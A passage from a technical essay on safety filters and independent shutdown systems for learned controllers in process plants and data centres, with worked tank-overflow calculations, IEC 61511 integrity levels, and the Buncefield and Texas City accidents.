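If the tank's pump can only fill at full flow or stay off, and the controller decides every ten seconds, the shield permits "on" only up to a level of 2.5 m and always permits "off". A shield can either show the controller only the permitted options or let it choose and replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one. *Residual Physics and Post-Posed Shielding for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Method* (Zhang, Mahbod and colleagues, 2024) uses the second method for air conditioning units in data centres.

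### Correcting the cooling of a data centre

The 2022 study by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed published account of a filter in a setting similar to an industrial plant, in this case a simulated server hall. Every 15 minutes, the learned controller sets the temperature and flow of the air that the cooling units blow into the hall. Before a command takes effect, a model predicts the hall's temperature. If the prediction is above the limit of 32°C, the filter searches for the smallest change to the two settings that would bring the temperature down to the limit.

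The quality of the correction depends on that model. A neural network predicted temperatures to within half a degree on average, but only after training on data from random and partly unsafe commands. Trained on ordinary records it did badly, for the reason that troubled both Google teams: conventional control rarely leaves its usual range. Wang and colleagues therefore started from the conservation of energy,

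dT/dt = (F/ρV)·(T_s − T) + P/(kV)

where T is the temperature of the hall, T_s and F the temperature and mass flow of the supply air, P the heat from the servers, V the volume of the hall and ρ the density of air. Only k has to come from the records. The equation has the right shape at temperatures the hall has never reached, and its average error was below 0.9°C even in the unsafe range.

They then drove the simulation with the load of a real data centre of 4,000 servers.

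| Controller | Total power (kW) | Violations | Median excess (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.69 | not given | not given |
| Learned, with penalties only | 79.48 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| Learned and corrected, assuming constant load for 15 minutes | 81.27 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Learned and corrected, assuming the fastest rise on record | 82.22 | 18 | 0.34 |

The best correction removed more than 99 per cent of the violations and increased power use by 3.4 per cent. The saving against conventional control fell only slightly, from 28 to 26 per cent. In the version that assumes constant load, the search took at most 0.2 seconds, which is negligible in a 15-minute cycle.

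Three quarters of the 18 remaining violations were smaller than 0.73°C. Setting the filter's limit one degree lower would probably have prevented most of them, but would have used a little more power. That approach is reasonable for servers but not for a tank of flammable liquid, where even one violation may be unacceptable.

In a separate test with a simpler load pattern, Wang and colleagues compared correction with switching. The corrected controller broke the limit five times in 50 days, while the switching controller, which they call Simplex, broke it hundreds of times. This result is weak evidence about the Simplex architecture as Sha designed it, because their version switched to maximum cooling only after the hall had become too hot.

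Temperature varies within a hall, so a finer simulation modelled 299 servers with separate sensors in the hot and cold aisles. A more detailed version of the filter kept the temperature difference almost entirely within its limit and saved about 14 per cent of total power, compared with about 15 per cent for an uncorrected controller.

#### Later work, and how little of it has left the simulator

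*Phyllis* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to data centres that gain new servers or air barriers. After each change, the filter supervises a short period of data collection, and the controller then trains on the updated models. In two simulated data centres, the temperature exceeded its limit by at most 0.74°C, and the controller used 5.7 to 13.8 per cent less energy than a PID loop.

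Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, propose a similar safety layer, which corrects commands by quadratic programming. They do not report how many violations it prevents. Their main performance figure is a saving of up to 200 kilotons of carbon dioxide a year from better cooling, in a simulation of a Malaysian data centre with an IT capacity of 18,350 kW. This figure needs correcting, because at the emission factor they give, 0.758 kg per kWh, the computers would account for only 122 kilotons if they ran at full power all year.

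Field evidence on filters is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reviewed 28 control studies and, judging from their abstracts, classified 18 as tested only in simulation and five as tested on hardware or in production. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported the production trial with the 14 to 21 per cent saving mentioned earlier, which covered 2,000 hours without a violation. The trial is evidence for careful training on past records, but a run without violations does not test a filter that never has to intervene.

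### When no permitted command exists

A filter needs at least one safe command to choose from, and the most common reason it has none is a badly chosen barrier. One example for the tank is b = 3 − h, which measures only the distance to the rim. With γ = 0.05, its condition allows full flow at 2.8 m and half flow at 2.9 m. The level rises from 2.8 m to 2.9 m in ten seconds, before the valve has begun to move, and from then on no command satisfies the condition. The earlier barrier avoids this because it includes the distance the level rises while the valve responds.

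Large disturbances can also push a plant out of the safe set, and two limits can contradict each other, as happened in the Trane trials. Programmers usually add a slack variable ξ, making the condition db/dt ≥ −γb − ξ, and penalise ξ heavily. The optimisation then always returns a command, but the safety guarantee no longer holds when ξ is above zero. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* counts how often this occurs, and plant operators should too. For a severe hazard, a positive ξ should start a trip.

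Wang and colleagues similarly consider it difficult to guarantee that no violations will occur, because the heat load is random. They suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone when frequent checks, every second for example, show that the temperature is near the limit. The unit would not depend on the filter's forecast.

The nearest safe command may also be a poor one. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) describes a robot heading for an obstacle. The smallest correction removes the part of the motion that points at the obstacle, and if that leaves no motion, the robot stalls. To prevent this, the paper changes how distance from the original plan is measured, so that a detour counts as closer than standing still.

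In a process plant, which safe command counts as "nearest" depends on the units. A filter that adds up squared changes in degrees and in kilograms per second treats a change of one degree as equal to a change of one kilogram per second, so different units would give a different correction. Both corrections are safe, but one may use far more energy, so engineers should choose the weight on each change deliberately.

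### Delay between decisions

The two corrected versions in the table differ only in what they assume about the load during the 15 minutes between decisions. A filter that assumes a constant load can approve a command that lets the hall overheat before the next check if the load rises five minutes later. Assuming the fastest rise on record cut the violations from 42 to 18, but the record covered four days, and the load may rise faster in the future. A cautious owner could instead assume the servers' maximum rated power and accept a smaller saving.

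*Phyllis* warns that a search for the corrected command may not finish within a control period when there are many variables. A grid of 100 values per setting has 10,000 points for the two settings of one hall and 10²⁴ for the 12 settings in the Trane trials. If the model has usable derivatives, the program can follow the slope to the answer instead of trying every point. If the answer still comes late, a predictive filter can fall back on its stored plan.

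### Chattering at the edge

A controller that saves energy by working close to a limit will trigger the filter repeatedly. The correction can then switch on and off rapidly and wear out the valve, as Jäger and colleagues describe.

A lower γ makes this less likely, because the correction then grows gradually and the valve doesn't jump. Engineers can also penalise changes between successive commands in the filter's optimisation, or end the correction at a lower level than the one that starts it, as with the two switching levels in a Simplex system. All three methods sacrifice some speed or storage.

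### Filters that are themselves learned

One option for a plant with many quantities is to train a neural network to recognise safe states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two ways of using such a network on simulated robots that have to avoid hazards. One filter simulates the backup plan before it accepts a command. With this filter, the robots had no violations and scored as well as or better than robots trained with constraints or with no protection. The other filter relies on the network's estimate of safety without a simulation. It reduced violations considerably but did not eliminate them.

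As in Black-Box Simplex, a network may propose the backup plan as long as something else checks it. If a network does the checking, the safety layer is as hard to verify as the controller, which was also the weakness of the learned constraints in the Trane trials. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a filter that keeps the form of a quadratic program, which engineers can analyse after training. In tests with increasingly noisy commands, this filter was the only method in the comparison with no observed violations. The test system was very simple, an object that speeds up or slows down along a line, so we don't yet know whether the analysis is practical for a distillation column.

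### Controllers that lean on the filter

Engineers can add a filter after training or train the controller with the filter in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) examines three changes to ordinary training: the filter corrects every command, the controller loses points for each correction, and each new episode starts from a state that passes the filter's safety check. The advantage of training this way is that the controller learns on the system it will later run and loses no training time to crashes.

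Controllers do worse when the filter is added only after training. *FAITH* (2026), a study of robots with many joints, found that leaving the filter's effect out of training lowered the controller's scores and made it propose more unsafe commands. It also found that a new controller trained behind a finished filter could do about as well as the original.

In theory, the filter need not reduce performance. If it passes every safe command unchanged, the best safe controller behaves the same with or without the filter, and training can still find that controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves a result of this kind. An overly cautious filter loses this benefit, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that excess caution harms performance most in the states where the controller could score best.

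The drawback is that the controller may never learn to be safe by itself. Suppose the tank's controller is rewarded for a full tank and is not penalized for corrections. It can command full flow at every step, rely on the filter to slow the filling, and still score highly without the tank ever overflowing. But if a technician or a software update disables the filter, the controller will overfill the tank, which a controller trained without a filter might have avoided.

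Penalising corrections reduces the controller's reliance on the filter, and engineers can measure how much remains. They can count violations in a simulator with the filter off and record how often the filter intervenes in the real plant. If it intervenes every time the tank is filled, it is routinely acting as a level controller. By HSE's reasoning, it should then count as part of the control system, whose failure can start an accident, so the tank needs some other protection in case the filter fails.

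## Independent shutdown systems and how often they are called on

If a tank's safety filter intervenes every time the tank is filled, the tank needs another layer of protection that ordinary operation never activates. The safety instrumented system provides this layer by carrying out the trip at the high-high level.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes two standards for such systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 unchanged. The IEC revised IEC 61511 in 2016.

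### Sensors, logic and valves

The tank's trip starts with a sensor, such as a float switch at the high-high level. The switch signals a logic solver, which may be a PLC built for safety work or just a few relays. The logic solver applies a fixed rule and operates the final element. For the tank this is a shut-off valve on the filling line, separate from the valve that the level controller moves. For a pump or compressor it is usually a breaker that cuts the power. Designers prefer a valve that a spring closes when its power or air supply fails, which leaves the tank in its safe state. Unless the design specification says otherwise, IEC 61511 also requires an emergency button that works without the logic solver.

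A switch can miss a high level or report one that isn't there, so designers often install several and let the logic solver count votes. "Two out of three" means that any two switches are enough to trigger the trip. Suppose each switch has a 1 per cent chance of missing a high level and a 1 per cent chance of reporting a false one, and that the switches fail independently.

| Votes needed to trip | Chance of missing a high level | Chance of a false trip |
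|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 out of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 out of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 out of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two out of three is popular because it reduces both errors. False trips cost production, and at some plants they are dangerous in themselves.

The shut-off valve may stand open for months and seize without anyone noticing. Technicians therefore carry out proof tests, in which they operate the trip on purpose to find hidden faults and repair them. The test interval largely determines how far anyone can rely on the trip. If a part fails unnoticed at an average rate λ and technicians test it every τ hours, the chance that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one. The average is the probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

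PFD ≈ λτ/2

When a trip has one sensor, one logic solver and one valve, all three have to work, so the trip's failure rate is the sum of theirs. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses hypothetical but realistic rates of 1 failure per million hours for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for the valve. With a yearly test, such a trip would fail on 1.8 per cent of demands. To reduce this to 0.5 per cent, technicians would have to test it every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year. The valve contributes 73 per cent of the total failure rate and the logic solver about 2 per cent, so a more reliable logic solver would hardly reduce it.

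### Safety integrity levels

The standards sort trips into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and colleagues list two scales for these levels, one for trips the plant seldom needs and one for trips it needs often or all the time.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
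| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A trip that fails on 0.5 per cent of demands is therefore in the SIL 2 range, but to qualify for that level it must also meet the standard's requirements for design, software, testing and changes. In the 2003 edition, one route to SIL 2 excludes logic solvers that use artificial intelligence. According to the text reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the calculation covers only part of the risk. Engineers can estimate how often parts wear out at random, but they cannot put a statistical figure on mistakes in design or maintenance.

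Engineers commonly choose the level by layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They take one accident and one cause, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply by the probability that each independent layer fails:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × P₁ × P₂ × …

If the result exceeds what the owner or the law tolerates, the plant needs another layer or a better one. *Buncefield Learning for Pipeline Operators* (Davis, 2025) reports that the industry group set up after the Buncefield explosion named layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as one suitable method for overfill protection at fuel depots, along with risk graphs and fault trees.

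### One demand in ten years, or one a year

Suppose the tank's ordinary level control fails dangerously once in ten years. The alarm gets no credit because it uses the same gauge, so each failure becomes a demand on the trip. The trip has its own float switch and valve and fails on 0.5 per cent of demands. The tank then overflows

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year

or about once in 2,000 years. If the owner tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, this trip is good enough.

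Now a learned controller takes over the level setpoint and keeps the tank fuller, because a full tank lets the next unit keep running through a longer supply failure. If this causes one demand a year, the tank overflows 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. The tank then overflows ten times as often, even though the trip is unchanged and still passes every test.

A controller that saves money by running slightly closer to a limit can cause a tenfold rise in demands on the shutdown system. Suppose the highest level each day varies around its average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The level reaches the trip point once in ten years if that point is 3.46 standard deviations above the average, and once a year if it is 2.78 above. Raising the average by about 7 cm is therefore enough to cause the tenfold rise. The exact figure means little, because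 real levels rarely follow a normal distribution so far from the average, but a small change in operation can easily use up an unrecognized safety margin.

The owner could try to make up for this by testing the trip more often. To get back to one overflow in 1,000 years with one demand a year, the owner would need a trip that fails on only 0.1 per cent of demands. At the failure rates above, technicians would have to test it every 488 hours, or about every 20 days. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent tests are hard to carry out and wear the equipment.

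IEC 61511 requires designers to record the demand rate they assume for each trip. An owner who installs a learned controller should review those assumptions, even if the project does not change the safety system. Counting demands after installation can also give an early warning that an assumed rate is too low. If demands average one a year, there is an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one in the first two years, compared with 18 per cent if they average one every ten years.

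### Where the low-demand formula stops applying

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that technicians usually find a fault before the plant needs the trip. IEC 61511 counts a trip as low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year, so the tank with the learned controller is at the boundary. Electropedia's *mode of operation (SIL)*, which follows IEC 61508, also requires that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests.

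Lundteigen and colleagues call the second condition outdated. On the podcast of the safety consultancy Kenexis, its president, Ed Marszal, argues the opposite: test frequency should decide, and the one-year line is technically wrong. He is right about the mathematics. If demands arrive at random at a rate d, and a fault counts as an accident when a demand finds it before a test does, the accident rate is approximately

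h = λ·[1 − (1 − e^(−dτ))/(dτ)]

This expression reduces to d·λτ/2, the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand (PFD), when dτ, the average number of demands between two tests, is small, and it approaches λ when dτ is large. The value of dτ does not depend on any fixed one-year period. The table uses the trip that technicians test every 2,439 hours.

| Demands per year | Simple formula: one overflow in | Fuller formula: one overflow in |
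|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 years | 2,020 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 219 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 42 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 29 years |

The simple formula is still adequate at one demand a year. At a hundred demands a year, it greatly overstates how often the tank will overflow, because the tank cannot overflow more often than the trip breaks down, which is about once in 28 years. This limit assumes that technicians repair the trip after every accident and that use does not wear it out. A shut-off valve that closes twice a week may well fail more often than one that moves four times a year.

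IEC's *Functional Safety* (2016), a correction to the current edition, allows a SIL 2 trip in low-demand use to depend on single parts. With more than one demand a year, the trip must still work after any one part has failed, which usually means duplicate sensors and valves. The tank's trip has no duplicates, and its 4.1 dangerous failures per million hours put it in the SIL 1 range on the hourly scale. A learned controller that raises the demand rate from one a year to two can therefore leave an unchanged SIL 2 trip short of the standard.

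### How much credit control can earn

HSE's old guidance gave ordinary control no credit for preventing accidents, but IEC 61511 gives it a little. Under the 2003 edition, a plant could claim only a risk reduction factor below 10 for a protective function in the control system, and the current edition allows exactly 10, as Marszal explains in another episode of the Kenexis podcast. A factor of 10 means the function fails one time in ten.

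One example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the liquid stops flowing, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a trip puts out the flame. Restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, so many plants program the control system to turn the flame down first and delay the trip. When this prevents a demand on the trip, the plant may claim credit for the control system's action.

The current edition limits how often a plant can make this claim. The plant may count one protective function in the control system if a control failure starts the accident, and two if something else does. Each function must be independent enough to justify its credit. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the functions should have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves, and share only the central processor. He also points out that a standby processor does not make the control system redundant, because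 the standby takes over only if the system detects the fault.

Engineers also may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to ten years. In another episode from Kenexis, Marszal says that somebody complains about this figure at every LOPA. He agrees that it is pessimistic for the hardware, but defends it because people often change control loops, or switch them to manual, without a formal review. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to design and maintain the controller as a safety system.

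#### What a learned controller could claim

The floor of one demand in ten years is the lowest rate that can be assumed for a controller, and not every controller qualifies for it. The figure is based on long experience with control loops, and a neural network that chooses setpoints has no comparable record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller causes less than one demand in ten years, its owner would need 30 years of operation without a demand, since e^(−0.1 × 30) is about 5 per cent. Thirty identical plants could provide this evidence in one year, but only if they all ran under similar conditions and nobody retrained the network. The four years without a demand at the ENEOS column are only enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 0.75 a year.

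Crediting a learned controller as a protective layer is even harder to justify. Showing that it handles at least nine emergencies out of ten would take 29 in a row without a failure. Engineers could stage these in a simulator, but the claim would then depend on the simulator's accuracy. The owner also can't credit the controller for stopping an accident that it started. For now, the owner should give it no credit and treat it as a possible cause of demands on the shutdown system. The assumed demand rate should be pessimistic, such as one a year, until the plant's own records justify a lower one.

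The fixed layers around it can do better. Suppose a Simplex monitor runs in the ordinary control system with its own gauge, its own input and output cards and a valve that the learned controller does not move. It may then claim a factor of 10. With one dangerous command a year from the learned controller, the overflow frequency becomes

1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

which is once in 2,000 years again. The monitor has to earn that factor through documentation and testing. It cannot claim more unless engineers build it to IEC 61511, however convincing the proof behind its switching rule, because the proof says nothing about a broken gauge or a mistake in the wiring.

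### When control and trip share a part

These multiplications assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose the level controller and the trip share one gauge to save money, and 0.02 times a year the gauge fails low without anyone noticing. Neither would then detect the rising level, so the gauge alone would cause an overflow once every 50 years on average, even with a perfect logic solver and valve. The rule in IEC 61511 against sharing a device without a risk analysis addresses this danger, and the text reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards names sensors and valves as parts that plants often consider sharing.

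Two gauges protect the tank less well if they are alike. If 5 per cent of gauge failures affect both at once, because the same deposit clogs them or the same technician miscalibrates them, the tank overflows 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a year from this cause. That is twice the 0.0005 from all separate failures. IEC's correction gives a similar example in its rules for very high risk reduction, in which the control loop and the trip use the same type of sensor. A float switch and a radar gauge are less likely to fail together than two gauges of the same type.

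Separate systems can also share faults in their logic. Grosvenor and colleagues report that in nuclear plants the main concern of this kind is a fault present in every copy of the same software, and that the established defence is to use different designs. The 61508 Association (2023), discussing products that combine control and safety, notes that a team that programs and maintains both systems can make the same mistake twice, so it advises separate teams, documents and procedures.

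### The Buncefield overflow

The tank at Buncefield, north of London, had an automatic gauge and an independent switch, but no learned controller. *Buncefield*, which the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority) published in 2011 after the criminal trials, explains how the gauge and the switch failed on the same night.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on its reading, so none sounded. The independent high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it failed to operate. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors, who could not see the flow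 rate themselves.

A cloud of vapour about 360 metres across spread over the site and a neighbouring car park. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. By then more than 250,000 litres of fuel had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fire burned for five days. The walls around the tanks leaked at their joints, so fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. The courts convicted five companies.

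#### The gauge and the padlock

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about 50 times a year. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would typically have assumed one control failure in ten years. Most of the times the gauge stuck, the tank was not endangered, because supervisors noticed and either freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle or called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody found the cause. The supervisors did not record the faults consistently in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

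Software could have detected the fault, since the level in a tank receiving petrol should not stay constant, but the supervisors got no warning. The official report says that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm in such a case. A paper on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes such a function as already installed, but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912.

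The switch failed because its test lever was not locked in the horizontal position. Technicians raised the lever to imitate a high level, checked that the alarm circuit responded, and returned it to horizontal. The same model could also detect low levels, and for that use technicians tested it by pushing the lever down. On a switch meant to detect a high level, the lower position disabled it. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to its customers. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay down or drop by itself after a proof test, disabling a switch that had just passed.

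The rule in this safety layer was correct and never changed, but the third premise, that the layer can act soon enough and strongly enough, depended on a padlock. The probability of failure on demand in the LOPA formula had risen from a small fraction to 1, so every demand that reached the switch became an overflow, and a better controller would not have prevented the overflow either.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, as the standards require, but the same contractor maintained both, and the same management failed to supervise that contractor. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the gauge's unreliability increased reliance on the switch, while the switch was often disabled, which increased reliance on the gauge. The site had already run Tank 912 for about three months in 2004 with a switch known to be broken, and a busy neighbouring tank for at least nine months with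 no independent switch.

Production pressure also led supervisors to fill the tanks closer to their limits. The amount of fuel passing through the terminal had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors used the alarms to control filling and, when space was short, sometimes let the level pass even the high-high alarm. A learned controller rewarded for throughput could learn to do the same at every tank on every shift.

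After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, so the switch keeps working even if nobody knows what the padlock is for.

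## When the plant no longer matches the assumptions

The tank's trip level of 2.6 m comes from a calculation that assumes the valve closes in 60 seconds and the gauge reads correctly. But valves slow down, gauges drift, and owners modify their plants. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions engineers built a controller or safety layer for and the conditions in which it operates. It has two effects that people often confuse. The learned controller may start to make bad decisions, which the safety layer is there to catch. The safety layer's own assumptions may also become false, in which case there may be nothing to catch those decisions.

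The tank can overflow even when the layer follows its rule exactly. Suppose dirt has slowed the valve in the earlier example from 60 seconds to 90. The level would rise 0.55 m after the order to close, from 2.6 m to 3.15 m, and about 300 litres would spill over the 3 m rim. If the valve is fine but the gauge reads 0.2 m low, the layer orders it to close at a true level of 2.8 m. The level would then reach 3.2 m, and about 400 litres would spill.

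The same change can also make the learned controller reach the limit more often. A controller trained to end a full-speed filling at 2.5 m has learned to command its valve to close at 2.1 m. If the same dirt has lengthened that valve's closing time to 90 seconds, the level ends at 2.65 m, and every such filling places a demand on the trip.

A gauge that reads 0.2 m low makes the controller hold the level 0.2 m too high. In the earlier example, the highest level of the day varied with a standard deviation of 10 cm and reached the trip point once in ten years. With this error, it would reach the trip point on about 26 days a year. If the trip has its own accurate gauge, the rise in recorded demands is a useful warning. Multiplying these demands by the trip's 0.5 per cent chance of failure gives one overflow in about 8 years, while the fuller formula, which suits such frequent demands, gives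 one in about 32 years. Before the drift, the tank overflowed once in 2,000 years. If the trip shares the faulty gauge, every demand at full inflow ends in an overflow, but the plant's records still show one demand in ten years, so the demand count gives no warning.

### Controllers in unfamiliar conditions

Li and colleagues simulated 40 days in a data centre and changed the conditions twice. The changes they consider include new temperature limits and extra servers. Going from 10 to 15 servers per rack, for example, raises the heat load from 700 to 900 kW. Controllers trained for one set of conditions needed several days of retraining after a change, during which the temperature strayed up to 4°C outside its permitted band. Li and colleagues' own system, which generates a new network for each new specification, kept violations near zero. It interpolates between conditions covered in training,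 so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle changes outside that range.

A filter that still used the old heat load would let through some such errors, which it could contain if it had a correct model of the fuller hall.

The safety layer can itself push a controller into unfamiliar conditions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes robots that learn from recorded demonstrations and then run behind a safety filter. When the filter steers a robot around an obstacle, the robot can end up in positions that no demonstration covered. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations beforehand. A tank controller trained on uninterrupted fillings could have the same problem when a filter holds the valve half shut. The filter's safety proof would still hold, but the filter may intervene more often.

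### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. No learned controller was involved. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. The liquid in its 52 m tall distillation column should have been only a couple of metres deep. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours while the outflow valve stayed shut, probably because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

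The level gauge covered a span of 1.5 m near the bottom of the column. It measured the level by the apparent weight of a hanging metal body, which decreased as the liquid covered more of it. Once the liquid covered the whole body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, however high the level rose. According to the CSB's tests, a fully covered gauge would read 100 per cent at a density of 0.705 times that of water. As the operators heated the liquid, its density fell to 0.55 times that of water, and the gauge read 0.55/0.705, or 78 per cent.

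| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The reading fell while the column filled. The operator thought this was normal because the level usually dropped as the column heated up.

There were two high-level alarms. The first, set at 72 per cent, used the gauge's reading. It had sounded at 3:09 that morning, during the initial filling, and stayed on until the explosion, so it could give no new warning. The second had its own switch and never sounded. Its parts were worn and misaligned, and staff had reported it several times in the previous two years. No automatic system stopped the inflow.

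At 13:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the column, and its weight raised the pressure until three relief valves opened. The valves sent nearly 200,000 litres to a drum that was too small to hold that much, and the drum's high-level alarm also failed to sound. Liquid shot out of the drum's stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour.

The technicians' data sheet for the gauge dated from 1975, when the column was used in a different process with a different liquid. The alarm rule itself was correct, but it depended on a gauge calibrated for the old liquid and on the level staying within the gauge's range.

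The written procedure told operators to leave the outflow valve in automatic with a setpoint of 50 per cent. The false reading stayed far above that, so an ordinary level loop would probably have kept the valve open throughout. The operators preferred a higher level because a loss of flow from the column would shut down the furnace. A learned controller penalised for furnace shutdowns could learn the same preference. With a setpoint of 85 per cent, the loop would have begun closing the valve while the column held more than 30 m of liquid.

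The CSB blames the organisation at least as much as the instruments. It describes budget cuts, repairs put off until after the restart, and operators who were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more consecutive days.

### Safety filters with the wrong model

A safety filter's guarantee applies to the model inside the filter. *SAFTER* (2026), which proposes one such filter, limits its safety result to its model and treats sensing and the model's simplifications as separate matters.

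In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the model is out of date. A simulated drone had to fly between obstacles while carrying an unknown load that added 30 per cent to its mass, and the wind reversed without warning at three points. The team ran each safety filter from the same 26 starting positions.

| What the filter assumes | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
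|---|---|---|
| True load and wind at every moment | 100% | 100% |
| No load and no wind | 46% | 0% |
| An estimate it keeps adjusting (three designs) | 62 to 88% | 92 to 100% |
| The worst case within fixed bounds | 100% | 0% |
| The best match from a bank of models | 100% | 100% |

The filter never failed with the true model but failed in more than half the runs with the outdated one. In a test with a real drone and a fan, the drone crossed its safety limit in six of eight flights when the filter used a fixed model, but stayed within it on every flight when the filter used a bank of models.

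Each collision under the three adjusting filters happened because the filter found no command that met its conditions and the program then passed on the unfiltered command. That is a poor default for a plant, where failure to find an acceptable command should start a trip.

A filter can also stop working without reporting a problem. The filter in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* did well in the earlier pole-balancing test but much worse on a simulated walking robot, where it reduced the violation rate only from 77.8 per cent to 37.0 per cent. Its model was so inaccurate that its allowance for error exceeded the robot's usual distance to the limit. Once the robot was well past the limit, every command satisfied the filter's condition, so the filter blocked nothing. Constrained training without a filter reduced the violation rate to 3.34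 per cent. This comparison reflects badly on filters, but the trained controller was tested in the conditions it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with a changed robot.

Learned filters add a further problem because they also depend on the conditions they were trained in. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), a controller broke its limits in 46 per cent of 50 trials. One learned filter cut this to 2 per cent, but another cut it only to 22 per cent. The second filter was more cautious, and it switched too often to a backup controller trained mainly on states already close to danger.

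Some evidence points the other way. *V-OCBF* (2025) added random noise of up to 20 per cent of the possible control action to a filter's commands for a ground vehicle, and safety declined only mildly. But the noise averaged zero, so errors in one direction tended to cancel errors in the other. A valve that has slowed by half errs in the same direction every time, so this test provides little evidence about that kind of fault.

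### Margins for bounded errors

If engineers know how large an error can get, they can allow for it in advance. At full inflow, the latest safe level for closing the tank's valve is

3 − e − 0.01d − 0.005T metres

where e is the most by which the gauge can read low, d the delay in seconds and T the closing time in seconds. With a perfect gauge, a delay of 10 seconds and a closing time of 60, this gives the familiar 2.6 m. For a gauge that may read 0.2 m low and a valve that may take 90 seconds, it gives 2.25 m. The tank then stores 700 litres less, about 13 per cent of the volume below 2.6 m. At an outflow of 10 litres a second, that is 70 seconds of supply.

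A margin covers errors only up to the size it was designed for. At Texas City, the gauge was wrong by more than 45 m in a 52 m column, so a margin large enough to cover the error would have left too little usable range to run the column.

Large margins can also make a plant useless. The worst-case filter in the drone simulation avoided every collision only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and did not return. Jäger and colleagues warn that robust margins may leave a filter with no permitted command.

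Some designs let a program find the right margin. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a filter for the continuous production of antibodies, in which a second program adjusts the margin to limit violations without excessive caution. This method suits limits on product quality, where a small violation does little harm and helps tune the margin, but not limits on a tank's level, where tuning the margin this way would mean letting the tank overflow.

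### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can also look for signs that an assumption has failed. For a tank, the simplest check is to compare the level gauge with the flow meters, since the level should change at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's cross-sectional area.

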